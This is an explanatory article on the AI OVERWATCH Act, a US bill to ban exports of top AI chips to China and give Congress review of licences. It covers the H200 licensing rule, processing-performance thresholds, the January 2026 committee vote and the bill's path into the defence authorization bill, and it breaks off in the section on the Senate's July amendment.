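# The AI OVERWATCH Act after its January 2026 committee vote

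## AI chip export controls and the January 2026 committee vote

The AI OVERWATCH Act is a bill in the United States Congress that would bar sales of the most powerful AI chips to China and a few other adversaries, and would let Congress review licences for less powerful ones. Representative Brian Mast, the Florida Republican who chairs the House Foreign Affairs Committee, introduced it as H.R. 6875 in December 2025. His committee approved it by 42 votes to 2 on 21 January 2026. A Senate version, S. 4456, followed in April, and in July the measure was added to the Senate's draft of the annual defence policy bill, but it had not become law as of 4 December 2026.

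AI chips are processors that do the enormous amount of arithmetic needed to train AI models and run them for users. American companies, above all Nvidia, design the best ones, and factories in Taiwan make them. China's chipmakers trail in design, but Khawam (2026), in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars*, an essay for the legal site Lawfare, puts more weight on their inability to produce enough advanced chips for China's own AI companies. US rules on what Nvidia can sell to China therefore matter a good deal. For years both American parties agreed that the best chips should not be sold there. The Trump administration moved away from that view in 2025, and the bill is a reaction to that change.

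### How the government licenses a chip

The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives the president broad authority over exports of "dual-use" goods, which have both civilian and military uses. Unlike earlier statutes of its kind, it has no expiry date, as the Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Export Control System and the Export Control Reform Act* notes. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), an office of the Commerce Department, runs the controls day to day. It keeps the Commerce Control List, which describes sensitive goods in technical terms, and sets licensing policy for particular destinations, users and uses. An exporter who needs a licence applies to BIS, which chairs a review that includes the departments of Defense, State and Energy, according to the Congressional Research Service (2021). Approvals can carry conditions, and GAO, the audit office of Congress, has argued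 that BIS should consult the other departments before it changes or removes those conditions.

The controls cover shipments out of the United States, re-exports from one foreign country to another, and in-country transfers, where a chip changes hands inside a foreign country.

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announces in advance how it will treat applications for each class of goods. Under a "presumption of denial", officials start by assuming they will refuse, so companies have little reason to apply. Under "case-by-case" review, they weigh each application individually. When BIS moved one Nvidia chip, the H200, from presumption of denial to case-by-case review in January 2026, it expected about 100 more applications a year. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the rule that made this change, took effect on the day it was published because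 the 2018 act exempts such rules from the usual public notice and comment. Congress had no vote on the rule and has none on individual licences.

A president can allow or ban sales of a chip to China very quickly, and in 2025 the administration did both. In April it announced a ban on sales to China of the H20, which Nvidia had designed to fall just under the existing limits. A few months later, according to Khawam, it announced that the sales could go ahead.

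### Total processing performance, and what separates an H200 from a Blackwell

To sort chips into classes BIS needs a number, and the main one is total processing performance. The definition is in the Federal Register's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), a rule of October 2023:

total processing performance = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length

MacTOPS is the chip's peak rate, in trillions per second, of multiplying two numbers and adding the result to a third. Each multiply-and-add counts as two operations, hence the 2. Bit length is the size of the numbers being multiplied. Datasheets usually count both operations already, so in practice the score is the advertised rate times the bit length. In the rule's example, a chip that performs 600 trillion operations a second on 8-bit numbers scores 600 × 8 = 4,800, and so does a chip that performs 300 trillion on 16-bit numbers. Under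 the 2023 rule, a score of 4,800 was enough by itself to put a chip on the control list. A score of 1,600 was enough if the chip also had a high "performance density", which is the score divided by the area of the chip's silicon.

For the main version of the H200, Nvidia advertises 3,958 trillion operations a second at 8 bits. That figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut in which the chip skips some of the zeros in its data. The rule counts only dense calculation, without the shortcut, and the dense rate is half as high:

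3,958 ÷ 2 = 1,979 trillion operations a second

1,979 × 8 = 15,832

The 16-bit figures give the same answer (1,979 with sparsity, 989.5 without, and 989.5 × 16 = 15,832). The formula includes bit length so that a chip doesn't score higher for running twice as fast on numbers half as long.

The January 2026 rule drew its line at 21,000, so the H200 clears it with about a quarter of the limit to spare. The rule also has a limit on memory bandwidth, the speed at which data moves between the chip and its memory. There the H200 manages 4,800 gigabytes a second against a ceiling of 6,500. (The match with the 4,800 in the 2023 rule is a coincidence.)

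The H200 is one generation behind Nvidia's Blackwell chips (SiliconANGLE, 2025). For export purposes, the difference is that the top Blackwell chips are above the 21,000 line, and "Blackwell" has become shorthand in Washington for any chip too powerful to sell to China. The H200 is still powerful. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimated that it was almost six times as powerful as the H20, until then the best chip that companies could legally export to China. Its report, summarised in a Reuters story on the website of the radio station WDEZ, estimated that Chinese laboratories could use H200s to build supercomputers that perform nearly as well as the best American ones, at a higher cost.

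### Trump's decision of December 2025 and the H200 rule

On 8 December 2025 President Trump wrote on social media that Nvidia could sell the H200 to "approved customers" in China. Fortune (2025) reported that the decision did not cover Blackwell or the generation after it, Rubin. Trump said he had informed China's president, Xi Jinping, who had responded positively. The post gave the government's share of the proceeds as "$25%", which a White House official confirmed meant 25 percent, up from the 15 percent proposed in August, according to ARY News' *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says*. The same approach would apply to AMD and Intel. Trump did not say how many chips could go to China.

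Administration officials saw this as a middle course. They did not want to send Blackwells, but they believed that sending nothing would help China's Huawei sell its own AI chips, according to a person familiar with the matter cited in Pakistan Today's *US to allow Nvidia H200 chip shipments to China, Trump says* (2025). Nvidia, whose chief executive Jensen Huang had long lobbied for looser export controls, called the decision "a thoughtful balance" in a statement that DW quoted.

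On 13 January 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced the rule that put the decision into effect, and the rule came into force two days later. Jeffrey Kessler, the Commerce under secretary in charge of BIS, said in the bureau's *Department of Commerce Revises License Review Policy for Semiconductors Exported to China* (2026) that controlled sales would "strengthen the American technology ecosystem". The government's 25 percent became a tariff. The law firm Morgan Lewis' briefing *BIS Revises Export Review Policy for Advanced AI Chips Destined for China* (2026) notes that the United States raised tariffs in parallel on chips covered by the same performance thresholds. Khawam adds that critics have questioned whether the tariff is legal.

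The H200 rule covers chips below both limits, on processing performance and on memory bandwidth, that were already on sale in the United States when BIS published it. Its named examples are the H200 and AMD's MI325X. Exports of these chips from the United States to users in China or Macau now get case-by-case review, provided that the applicant certifies a list of things and supplies supporting information:

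- American customers will not wait longer for their own orders, and the exports will not use up factory capacity that would otherwise make similar or better chips for American users.
- Total exports of the chip to China and Macau will stay within 50 percent of what customers in the United States have received since it went on sale, in terms of total processing performance.
- The chips are not for military or military-intelligence use, or for nuclear, missile, chemical or biological weapons, and no barred party will get remote access to them.
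- The buyer has procedures for screening its own customers and has described its physical security. BIS also receives a list of intended remote users in China, Russia, Iran and five other places.
- A buyer that rents out computing power will not pass on the weights of models trained on the chips (the numbers that make up a finished model) to users whom the application did not disclose, unless BIS agrees.
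- An independent laboratory with its headquarters in the United States and no stake in the deal will test a sample from every shipment, on American soil, before it leaves.

An applicant who does not provide the certificate, or commit to providing it before export, faces the old presumption of denial. The presumption also applies to sales to the foreign branches of Chinese companies and, as Covington's *U.S. Commerce Department Revises License Review Policy for Exports* (2026) emphasises, to re-exports and transfers within China. BIS reviews complete applications but can still refuse them.

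Some of these conditions are much easier to enforce than others. The laboratory test takes place in the United States before the chips are exported. The promises about military use and remote access concern what happens afterwards in Chinese data centres, and BIS would depend largely on the exporter for that information, which the exporter would get from the buyer. BIS says it will routinely check what applicants certify, using whatever methods it considers appropriate. Janet Egan and James Sanders of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, nonetheless saw "significant verification challenges", in a passage that Khawam cites. The 50 percent cap is easier to check but also generous. A company that had delivered a million units of a chip to American customers could send half a million to China. Khawam estimates that the cap would allow nearly 900,000 H200-equivalents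 in total, around twice what China's own factories are expected to produce in 2026.

### The markup of 21 January 2026

Mast introduced his bill on 18 December, ten days after Trump's post. FDD Action, a conservative-leaning national security group, endorsed it in *H.R. 6875, the AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which lists six original cosponsors, all Republicans. One was John Moolenaar, who chairs the House's select committee on China. The bill had 15 cosponsors by the day of the markup, the meeting at which a committee amends a bill and votes on it.

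Mast first offered a full replacement text, which he said drew in part on "technical assistance" from the administration, and the committee adopted it without objection. It required a licence and a period of congressional review for sales of chips above one threshold, and prohibited selling adversaries chips above a higher one. Bloomberg Government's *House Seeks Say Over AI Chip Sales After Nvidia's China Win* (2026) said the higher threshold would ban Blackwell sales to China for at least two years, which would write existing controls into law. The ban was new to the bill, and the Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove's *Mast bill to expand chips oversight advances in House* (2026) directly attributes the Democrats' support to it.

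The final vote was 42 to 2 in favour. Republicans Andy Barr of Kentucky and Rich McCormick of Georgia voted against. A third Republican, Darrell Issa of California, voted "present", a formal abstention.

The wide margin overstated the committee's agreement. Its senior Democrat, Gregory Meeks of New York, had introduced his own bill in December to prohibit H200 sales outright. A week before the markup, he and Gabe Amo of Rhode Island publicised a letter to the commerce secretary opposing the president's decision to allow the sales. *Amo, Meeks Challenge Trump, Secretary Lutnick Plan to Sell Advanced AI Chips* (Office of Rep. Gabe Amo, 2026) summarises the letter. Meeks told the committee that he wished Mast's bill banned the H200 as well, but that it would at least delay sales and allow oversight. Amo then proposed a non-binding statement that selling H200s to China endangers national security.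 The committee rejected it along party lines, Roll Call's *Chip export bill advances in House Foreign Affairs* (2026) reported, with Mast objecting that it would "disregard" the security conditions in his bill. Republicans on the committee were willing to give Congress a say over future H200 licences, but not to declare that the president had been wrong to allow them.

Mast compared the chip sales to arms sales, which Congress has reviewed since 1976. He said he would have no business limiting Nvidia's sales if the chips were only for video games, but these would shape "the future of military warfare". Warren Davidson, an Ohio Republican, addressed the bill's critics outside the committee, who included the White House AI adviser David Sacks and a number of conservative influencers. Davidson said the bill carried out Trump's own plan for American leadership in AI. This account comes from Axios'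 *Bill to curb chip sales to China advances out of committee*.

Issa gave the only detailed criticism from the Republican side. He thought the bill would turn Congress into a regulator, and said that "Congress is not a good regulator". He also worried that a review at the end of the licensing process might delay production. He suggested moving the review to the beginning and hoped the bill would be revised together with the administration.

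Barr and McCormick did not speak, so their reasons can only be inferred. In November 2025, before the bill existed, McCormick told an audience at the Hudson Institute's *Congressman Rich McCormick on Securing American AI Leadership* (2025) that American chips had to remain the world's industry standard and that limits on selling basic ones would hand the market to China. He said he had talked to Huang about this the week before. He also said that the country should not give away its best technology, so it is unclear from the speech how he would regard a ban on Blackwells. He was willing to legislate on export controls. In April 2026 the committee voted 44 to 0 to approve his own bill to amend the Export Control Reform Act, according to the House Foreign Affairs Committee's *Foreign Affairs Markup Summary* (2026).

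Barr's vote is harder to explain. He was not opposed to economic measures against China: in December 2025 the Office of Rep. Andy Barr (2025) celebrated the passage of his FIGHT China Act, which restricts American investment in Chinese military and surveillance companies. The same announcement praised the act for making a Trump policy permanent, whereas Mast's bill would have constrained one. That may explain his vote, but Barr has not said so.

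### From committee to law, and the defence bill

A favourable committee vote is a recommendation to the full House. It settles the text the committee wants the House to consider and shows the leadership how much support the bill has. It does not change any export rule, so BIS had the same power to license H200s on 22 January as on 20 January.

After the vote, the committee sends the bill to the House, normally with a written report. Scheduling it is then largely up to the majority leader, Steve Scalise, who had taken no position on the bill at the time of the markup, according to Axios. Bills with wide support can move quickly under suspension of the rules, which requires a two-thirds majority. The AGOA Extension Act, a trade bill, passed this way by 340 to 54 after a committee vote of 37 to 3, according to wtfvote.us' *AGOA Extension Act* page. Otherwise, the Rules Committee proposes terms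 of debate, which the House must first accept. The House sometimes rejects them, as it did on 30 June 2026, when members voted down the terms for a group of bills by 224 to 198, according to the House Rules Committee's *H.R. 8595* (2026).

The bill then goes to a Senate committee, which for export controls is the Banking Committee. If the full Senate passes a version, both chambers must agree on identical wording before the president can sign or veto it. Overriding a veto takes a two-thirds vote in each chamber. All of this must happen before the current two-year Congress ends in early January 2027. Even bills that pass the House easily can move slowly. According to the legislative database LegiPlex, the House passed one foreign affairs bill by voice vote in June 2025, and the Senate committee approved it the following January. The bill went onto the Senate's calendar in February 2026, where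 it still needed a vote.

This is why sponsors of stalled bills look to the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the annual defence policy bill. A measure inside it needs no floor time of its own. A president can stop the measure only by vetoing the whole bill, and members who would vote against it alone may accept it as part of the package. Mast knew this route well. In December 2025 the House Foreign Affairs Committee celebrated the passage of several of its measures in that year's NDAA (*Chairman Mast Applauds NDAA Passage with HFAC-led Amendments*, 2025).

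Congress has used the NDAA for export controls before. The Export Control Reform Act became law in August 2018 as part of an NDAA. Khawam notes that Congress also used the fiscal 1999 NDAA to move commercial satellites from the Commerce Department's control to the State Department's, out of concern about technology reaching China. But leaders of the two chambers negotiate the final text and can add or remove provisions. In December 2025 they dropped the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones.

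## What the bill would do, and how its text changed

The AI OVERWATCH Act has had six versions, which differ in important ways. The first is Mast's original bill, H.R. 6875, the U.S. House of Representatives' *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2025). His committee replaced its text with a second version in January. The third is the companion bill, S. 4456, the U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), which Jim Banks, an Indiana Republican, introduced on 30 April with Elizabeth Warren, a Massachusetts Democrat, and four other senators. In late June Mast proposed adding a fourth version to the House's defence bill, in the U.S. House of Representatives' *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026). A fifth went into the Senate's defence bill in July, and press reports in early December described a sixth.

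S. 4456 and Mast's June amendment share nearly all their wording and are the best guide to how the bill would work. Khawam gives a detailed account of the January version. The July terms come mainly from a summary by Banks' office and the December terms from press reports. Congress had not published the final text as of 4 December 2026, so the December terms could still change.

### Covered chips and restricted chips

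The bill would create two classes of AI chip. A "covered integrated circuit" needs a licence before it can go to a country of concern. A "restricted integrated circuit" cannot go there at all.

A chip is covered if it falls under the classification numbers that BIS already uses for advanced AI chips and the computers built around them, or if it is functionally equivalent to such a chip. It is also covered if it meets any one of these thresholds, which are the same in H.R. 6875, S. 4456 and the June amendment:

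- a total processing performance of 4,800 or more
- a total processing performance of 2,400 or more, with a performance density of at least 1.6
- a total processing performance of 1,600 or more, with a performance density of at least 3.2
- memory bandwidth of at least 1,400 gigabytes a second, or at least 1,100 for the links between chips, or at least 1,700 for the two together

The H200's score of 15,832 is more than three times the first threshold, and its memory bandwidth of 4,800 gigabytes a second is more than three times the memory threshold. The bandwidth test could also bring in much weaker chips. Khawam thinks the H20 probably falls below the processing thresholds but may have fast enough memory to be covered anyway. Servers and other products that contain a covered chip are also covered. Chips that are not designed or marketed for data centres, such as gaming cards, are not covered,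 and S. 4456 also excludes ordinary central processors.

H.R. 6875 as introduced had no restricted class. Under that text BIS could have licensed even a Blackwell for China, as long as it notified Congress first and Congress did not stop it. The committee added the restricted class in January, and S. 4456 and the June amendment kept it. In those two texts a chip is restricted if it meets any of three tests:

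- It has a total processing performance of 21,000 or more.
- It has a total processing performance of 1,600 or more and a performance density of at least 21.
- It first went on sale after 1 January 2026 and meets any of the three processing thresholds for covered chips.

The figure of 21,000 matches the H200 rule, but the restricted class has no equivalent of that rule's ceiling on memory bandwidth.

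The third test is meant to stop chipmakers from designing new products to fit just under the limit, as Nvidia did with the H20. It would ban a new chip with a score of 5,000, even though the H200, which has more than three times the processing power, could still get a licence because it was on sale before 2026. In these two texts, the bill is closer to a ban on every new data-centre AI chip of any real power, along with the strongest existing ones, than to the ban on Blackwells that press reports usually describe.

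No version would ban the H200, as the rival bill from Meeks, the RESTRICT Act (H.R. 6879), would have done.

### The licence

BIS would have to require a licence for any export, re-export or in-country transfer of a covered chip to a buyer that is located in a country of concern, or whose headquarters or ultimate parent's headquarters are in one. A sale to a Chinese company's subsidiary in Singapore, for example, would need a licence.

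The countries are China (including Hong Kong and Macau), Russia, Iran, North Korea and Cuba. H.R. 6875 also named Venezuela under Nicolás Maduro. The later texts drop Venezuela and let the secretary of state add countries from Group D:5, a BIS list of countries under an American arms embargo.

BIS could not meet the requirement with a general licence, a standing permission that covers many sales. Every sale would need its own application, and BIS would have to send Congress a separate set of papers for each approval. If BIS approved most of the 100 or so extra applications a year that it expected under the H200 rule, it would send Congress nearly two sets a week.

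### What Commerce must certify

Before approving a licence, BIS would send the House Foreign Affairs Committee and the Senate Banking Committee a copy of the application and the proposed licence. The papers would include the number and type of chips, the end user and any conditions. Under S. 4456 and the June amendment, BIS would also have to certify four things:

- "Verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" ensure that the end user has not supported the military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities of a country of concern, directly or indirectly, and will not do so. The US government must also have no information suggesting otherwise.
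- The sale will not harm the American defence industrial base, including the supply of chips and their main components to American customers.
- The sale will not harm American technology leadership or reduce the country's lead over the buyer's country in total installed computing power.
- The sale will not harm national security.

BIS would attach the analysis behind each certification and an assessment of how the sale would affect the American share of the world market for AI models, cloud services and chips. The director of national intelligence could add a dissenting assessment.

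These conditions are demanding if officials apply them literally. Every H200 that goes to China adds to the country's installed computing power, which slightly shrinks the American lead unless the buyer would otherwise have obtained the same computing power elsewhere. An official who read the third certification strictly could therefore hardly ever sign it. The first is nearly as hard to sign, because it covers the buyer's past as well as its future and includes indirect support. For a country such as China, whose laws can oblige companies to help the security services, BIS would also have to explain how the licence conditions deal with that threat. But BIS itself would decide what counts as harm, and none of the three full texts gives anyone else the power to reject a certification, so a department that wanted the sales to go ahead could read the conditions loosely.

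H.R. 6875 had a tougher supply test than S. 4456. It required BIS to certify that there were enough chips and components, such as high-bandwidth memory, to meet all American demand. With chips in short supply, this requirement alone might have stopped most sales. S. 4456 dropped this wording but added the national security certification and the clause about information in the government's possession.

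The July version seems to have changed much more. *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (Office of Senator Jim Banks, 2026) lists certifications that exports will not undermine American supply or divert factory capacity, break existing controls on users and uses, or give unauthorised parties remote access. The summary does not mention installed computing power, or a buyer's past or indirect support for the Chinese military. These conditions are close to what exporters must already certify to BIS under the H200 rule, and Banks' office described the bill as writing the rule's controls into law. If the summary is a fair guide, BIS would have to vouch for much less than before, and would mostly be certifying to Congress what exporters had already certified to it.

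### The 30-day wait, and whether Congress could block a licence

BIS could not issue the licence until at least 30 days after the two committees received the certification. S. 4456 and the June amendment extend the notice period to 60 days if the papers arrive between 10 July and 7 September, when Congress takes its summer recess. Khawam describes the same extension in the January text.

Reports disagree about what Congress could do during that time, partly because the versions differ. Under every version, BIS can issue the licence if Congress does nothing for 30 days. Tom's Hardware's *Congress wants veto power over Trump administration for AI chip exports* wrongly described the House bill as requiring Congress to approve each sale.

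H.R. 6875 would let Congress stop BIS from issuing a licence by enacting a joint resolution against the sale within the 30 days. The bill would also give such resolutions priority. In the Senate, they would follow the special procedure that Congress created for arms sales in 1976. In the House, once a committee had reported a resolution, a motion to take it up would be "highly privileged", meaning it could go ahead of other business. According to Khawam, the January committee text also included the joint-resolution provision.

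S. 4456 does not provide for a joint resolution to block a sale. Congress gets the papers and the licence waits 30 days, but the text provides for nothing further. *Banks Introduces AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026), the summary from Senator Jim Banks' office, covers the certifications but does not mention Congress blocking a sale.

Mast's June amendment restored the joint resolution but not the priority procedures. It also limited the licensing details that a resolution could mention to the quantity and type of chips and the end user, presumably to keep the rest of the application confidential. The drafting is flawed because the summer notice period is 60 days, but a resolution counts only if Congress enacts it within the first 30. For papers sent in late July, those 30 days would end before the recess does.

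The legal difference between S. 4456 and the June amendment is smaller than it appears. A joint resolution of this kind is a law, so the president must sign it or Congress must override his veto. Congress can already pass a law to stop a chip sale at any time, and it still could under S. 4456. The new power in H.R. 6875 was procedural, because the bill would have made it harder for leaders, especially in the Senate, to keep a resolution from coming to a vote. The June amendment restored the joint resolution but left out most of the procedures that made it useful.

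The evidence is thinner for the later versions. Banks' July summary mentions certification to Congress but not a power to block licences. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026), a December article on the technology site Paktechstan that cites Bloomberg, reports that Congress would have a 30-day window to block licences. If that is right, the December terms include the House's joint resolution. But reporters have previously described a simple waiting period as a power to block, and only the final wording will show whether the priority procedures also returned.

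### The freeze on licences and the AI strategy

On the day it became law, the bill would end every existing licence to send covered chips to a country of concern, including any BIS granted under the H200 rule. BIS would then have to refuse all new applications until 14 days after the administration sent Congress a strategy on AI competition with China. S. 4456 and the June amendment require BIS to refuse them within one business day.

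H.R. 6875 called this document a national security strategy. The later texts call it the "American Artificial Intelligence Victory Strategy" and require a plan to win the AI race, with policy recommendations. In all three texts, the strategy must also assess whether China would cut back its efforts to make its own AI chips if it could buy American ones. That question is central to the dispute over chip sales, and the administration's case for selling H200s depends heavily on the answer being yes, or at least on American sales slowing Huawei down. The strategy must also estimate what China's AI capabilities would be if it had only its own chips, made with its own equipment.

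None of the three texts sets a deadline for the strategy, so the freeze would never end if the administration never wrote one. This would give an administration that wants to sell H200s a strong reason to write it quickly. But BIS would have to refuse any application that arrived during the freeze, so a company would have to apply again on the fourteenth day after the strategy and then wait 30 days. The earliest possible licence would therefore come 44 days after the strategy, or 74 in summer, assuming BIS completed its own review instantly.

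Banks' July summary mentions the strategy but not the freeze or the end of existing licences. It is possible that the senators dropped both.

### The exemption for trusted American companies

The bill would also loosen some controls. American companies with data centres abroad, such as Amazon, Microsoft and Google, currently need licences to send advanced chips to many countries that are not adversaries. A company that BIS designated a "trusted United States person" could ship without these licences, as long as it or its subsidiaries kept ownership and control of the chips.

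To qualify, a company would have to meet security standards, keep at least half of its covered computing power in the United States and pass an annual audit or attestation. Owners based in countries of concern could hold no more than 10 percent of the company. S. 4456 and the June amendment added standards for checking customers and removed all Group D:5 countries from the exemption. BIS would have 90 days to consult the public and write the rules, and would have to consider extending the scheme to companies from allied countries.

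In both texts, a restricted chip is by definition also a covered one, so the exemption extends to Blackwells. A trusted company could install them in Britain or Japan without a licence. Banks' office promoted the exemption in May as a fast track for exports to allies, but omitted it from its July summary. Like the freeze, it may no longer be in the bill.

### How long the ban on Blackwells would last

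Accounts of the bill in January usually put the length of the ban at two years. The Office of Rep. Sydney Kamlager-Dove said the committee's amendment prohibited the sales "for two years", and Bloomberg Government said at least two years. But in S. 4456 and the June amendment the ban has no end date, so BIS must refuse every licence for a restricted chip until Congress changes the law.

The two years most likely come from another clause, which bars BIS from changing the technical definition of either class until 24 months after the administration submits the strategy to Congress. Khawam found the same 24-month lock in the January text, along with a ban that had no exceptions or waivers. Once the lock expired, BIS could raise the 21,000 threshold to, say, 40,000, and existing chips below the new figure could become merely covered. BIS would first have to find that the change did not harm national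 security, consult the two congressional committees, update the strategy and win a majority vote of the Operating Committee for Export Policy, in which Commerce sits with other departments. So "at least two years" is roughly right, but the period would begin when the strategy is submitted, and the ban would continue after the lock on the definitions expired.

The figure became 18 months in July. Banks' summary says the bill affirms Trump's policy of prohibiting exports of the most advanced chips and "extends it for 18 months". A news report that the Office of Senator Jim Banks reposted as *Tech* (2026) said the new version would shorten the ban from two years. The ban might actually expire after 18 months, or the lock might just be shorter. H.R. 6875 as introduced had an 18-month lock on its definition of covered chips, so a return to that number would not be surprising, but Banks' wording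 fits a fixed term better. Faisal's "at least 18 months", in December, could fit either reading.

When an 18-month ban on selling Blackwells to China ended, BIS would regain the discretion it has now. Its current policy is a presumption of denial, so the ban's end would not by itself allow sales. But a president who wanted to allow them could then change that policy as quickly as Trump changed it for the H200.

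### Remote access to chips outside China

A Chinese AI company can rent time on chips over the internet, for example in a Malaysian data centre. H.R. 6875, S. 4456 and the June amendment do little about this. Their licence requirement applies when a chip moves to a Chinese company or into China, but a rented chip stays with its owner in Malaysia. The three texts mention remote access only in the security standards for trusted American companies and, in H.R. 6875, among the subjects of the strategy.

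Remote access became part of the certifications in July, but that provision concerns less advanced chips going to countries of concern, and addresses the risk that a barred user might log in to a data centre whose owner has a licence. Rules aimed at Chinese companies renting chips in other countries first appear in the December terms. Faisal writes that Senator Dave McCormick, a Pennsylvania Republican, backed the language. (Rich McCormick, who voted against the bill in committee, is a different person.) The final text will have to specify whether cloud companies need a licence to rent to Chinese customers or only have to check who their customers are.

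### The versions compared

| Version | Blackwell-class chips | H200-class chips: role of Congress |
|---|---|---|
| H.R. 6875 as introduced, 18 December 2025 | No ban; same treatment as other covered chips | 30-day wait; may block by joint resolution, with priority procedures |
| Committee text, 21 January 2026 | Banned; definition locked for 24 months after the strategy | 30-day wait; may block by joint resolution |
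| S. 4456, 30 April | Banned with no end date; same lock | 30-day wait; notice only |
| Mast's amendment, 27 June | Banned with no end date; same lock | 30-day wait; may block by joint resolution, without priority procedures |
| Senate defence bill, July | Banned for 18 months | Receives certifications; no power to block in Banks' summary |
| December terms | Banned for at least 18 months | 30-day window to block, according to Faisal |

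The other addition in Mast's June amendment is an annual Defense Department report on how the Chinese military uses AI and exploits its access to American chips.

### An H200 order and a Blackwell order

Suppose that a large Chinese cloud company orders 10,000 H200s from Nvidia for a data centre in China.

Under the H200 rule, BIS reviews the order case by case. Nvidia certifies that it meets the rule's conditions, and BIS decides after consulting the other departments. Congress has no formal role.

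Mast's June amendment is the latest version with a full text available. It would not repeal the H200 rule, so Nvidia would still have to meet that rule's requirements. The H200 is a covered chip, not a restricted one, because it scores less than 21,000 and was on sale before 2026. If the administration had not yet delivered its strategy, BIS would refuse the application within one business day. Otherwise BIS would review it and, if it wanted to approve, prepare the four certifications. BIS could issue the licence on 31 March if the papers reached the committees on 1 March, but would have to wait until 30 September if they arrived on 1 August. Congress could stop the sale by enacting a joint resolution that named the buyer and the number of chips.

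The certifications might be a bigger obstacle than the joint resolution. Khawam notes that the Defense Department has identified Tencent as a "Chinese Military Company". For a sale to Tencent, BIS would have to certify that the US government had no information indicating that the company had ever supported China's military, even indirectly, despite that designation. Under the July terms, BIS would apparently only have to certify that the sale broke no existing control on users or uses, which would be much easier.

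Suppose the company orders 10,000 top-end Blackwells instead. These score above 21,000, so the H200 rule does not cover them and the application faces the presumption of denial. BIS would almost certainly refuse it, but the presumption is only a policy, and BIS could make an exception or rewrite it without asking Congress. Under the June text, BIS would have to refuse. It would send Congress no papers, because there would be no licence to review, and neither the commerce secretary nor the president could waive the ban. A new, slower Blackwell would also be banned unless it scored too low to meet any of the processing thresholds. The July and December terms would also bar the sale, for 18 months or more.

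The cloud company might then try to rent the same Blackwells from a Malaysian company's data centre. The December terms might prevent that, but the June text would not.

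## From the committee vote to the defence bill, January to October 2026

After the committee vote on 21 January, H.R. 6875 made no visible progress as a separate bill. By October the measure's best chance of becoming law was a proposed amendment to the Senate's version of the NDAA, which the Senate had not yet begun to debate. The 42 to 2 committee vote appears to have been the only recorded vote on the measure in Congress.

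### H.R. 6875 after the markup

After a House committee votes for a bill and files its written report, the clerk places the bill on a calendar, a list of measures ready for the full House to consider.

H.R. 6875 seems never to have reached a House vote. In late June, Modern Action's *Contact Congress about H.R. 6875*, a page on a civic website, still listed the bill as in committee. This is weak evidence, because the page gave a referral as the latest action and omitted the January committee vote. But press reports from July to September also mention no House vote on H.R. 6875, only the committee's approval and the defence bill.

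House leaders do not appear to have given a reason. They probably had the votes, since a bill with that much support in committee would normally have a good chance of winning the two-thirds majority needed under suspension of the rules. More likely, they did not want to schedule it. Steve Scalise, the majority leader, had taken no position in January, and a floor vote would have meant asking Republicans to limit a decision that Trump had made only weeks earlier. That is an inference from the circumstances, though, and Mast may also have preferred to wait for the NDAA, which had carried his committee's measures the year before.

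### The House defence bill

The House Armed Services Committee approved its NDAA, H.R. 8800, in early June by 44 votes to 12. The committee had spent 14 hours on about 900 amendments, according to Donnelly in *Fiscal 2027 NDAA approved by House Armed Services Committee*. The next chance to add the chip bill was on the House floor.

House members who want to amend a major bill first submit their text to the Rules Committee, which decides which amendments can have a vote. Mast submitted the AI OVERWATCH Act in a draft dated 27 June. Two other Republicans submitted related bills. Michael Baumgartner of Washington offered the MATCH Act, on chipmaking equipment, and Bill Huizenga of Michigan offered the Chip Security Act, on tracing exported chips.

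On 30 June, the House voted down the terms of debate for a group of bills that included the NDAA, amid an unrelated dispute. Conservatives were angry that the Senate had stalled the SAVE America Act, which would require proof of citizenship to vote in federal elections and restrict voting by mail, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). Fourteen Republicans voted with the Democrats, as E&E News' *Conservative rebellion keeps House floor frozen* reported. One was Scalise, who immediately filed a motion to have the vote reconsidered later, which only a member of the winning side can do. Most House business had already stopped the previous week.

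In July the House Rules Committee wrote new terms that, like its first version, allowed votes only on amendments in an attached list. Baumgartner's entry on that list is an extra $5 million for reactive materials that make munitions more lethal. The MATCH Act does not appear under his name. Mast's amendment needed a place on the list because he had drafted it as an addition to the text the House was about to debate, and that text did not contain his bill.

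The House passed the NDAA on 22 July by 219 to 206, with six Democrats in favour and seven Republicans against, according to MeriTalk. The $1.15 trillion bill had lost most of the Democratic support it had in committee. Mike Rogers, the Alabama Republican who chairs the Armed Services Committee, told members who disliked parts of the bill that the vote was "just a single step in a long process", as quoted in Breaking Defense's *House passes 2027 NDAA while measure remains stalled in the Senate* (2026).

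The House bill very probably did not include the AI OVERWATCH Act. *House passes NDAA with energy, minerals language* (Picon, 2026) lists amendments on geothermal energy, electric vehicles and critical minerals but none on chips, though Picon, as an energy reporter, had little reason to mention them. Roll Call's September article *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) is better evidence, because it mentions only the Senate's version of the NDAA when describing the plan to attach chip bills.

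This mattered for the final negotiations because a provision that both chambers have passed is usually kept. If only one chamber wants a provision, it has to bargain for it, as the Senate did unsuccessfully for the GAIN AI Act in 2025.

### S. 4456 in the Senate

The Senate Banking Committee's *Banks, Warren Introduce AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) lists the five original cosponsors of S. 4456, which Banks introduced on 30 April: Democrats Warren, Catherine Cortez Masto of Nevada and Jeanne Shaheen of New Hampshire, and Republicans Tom Cotton of Arkansas and Pete Ricketts of Nebraska. Including Banks, the bill started with three senators from each party. Mast's bill had started with only Republican cosponsors.

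The bill went to the Banking Committee, where Warren is the senior Democrat and the chairman, Tim Scott, a South Carolina Republican, controls the agenda. There is no sign that the committee held a markup or a vote on S. 4456. A 15 July news report, reposted by Senator Jim Banks's office, credits only the House Foreign Affairs Committee with advancing the bill. By then, Banks and Warren had been pressing for some time to put the bill in the NDAA, which would avoid a separate vote in the Banking Committee.

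### The manager's amendment of July

The Senate Armed Services Committee wrote its own NDAA in June, and the version it approved did not include the AI OVERWATCH Act. The act became a candidate for inclusion in the Senate bill a month later, through the manager's amendment.

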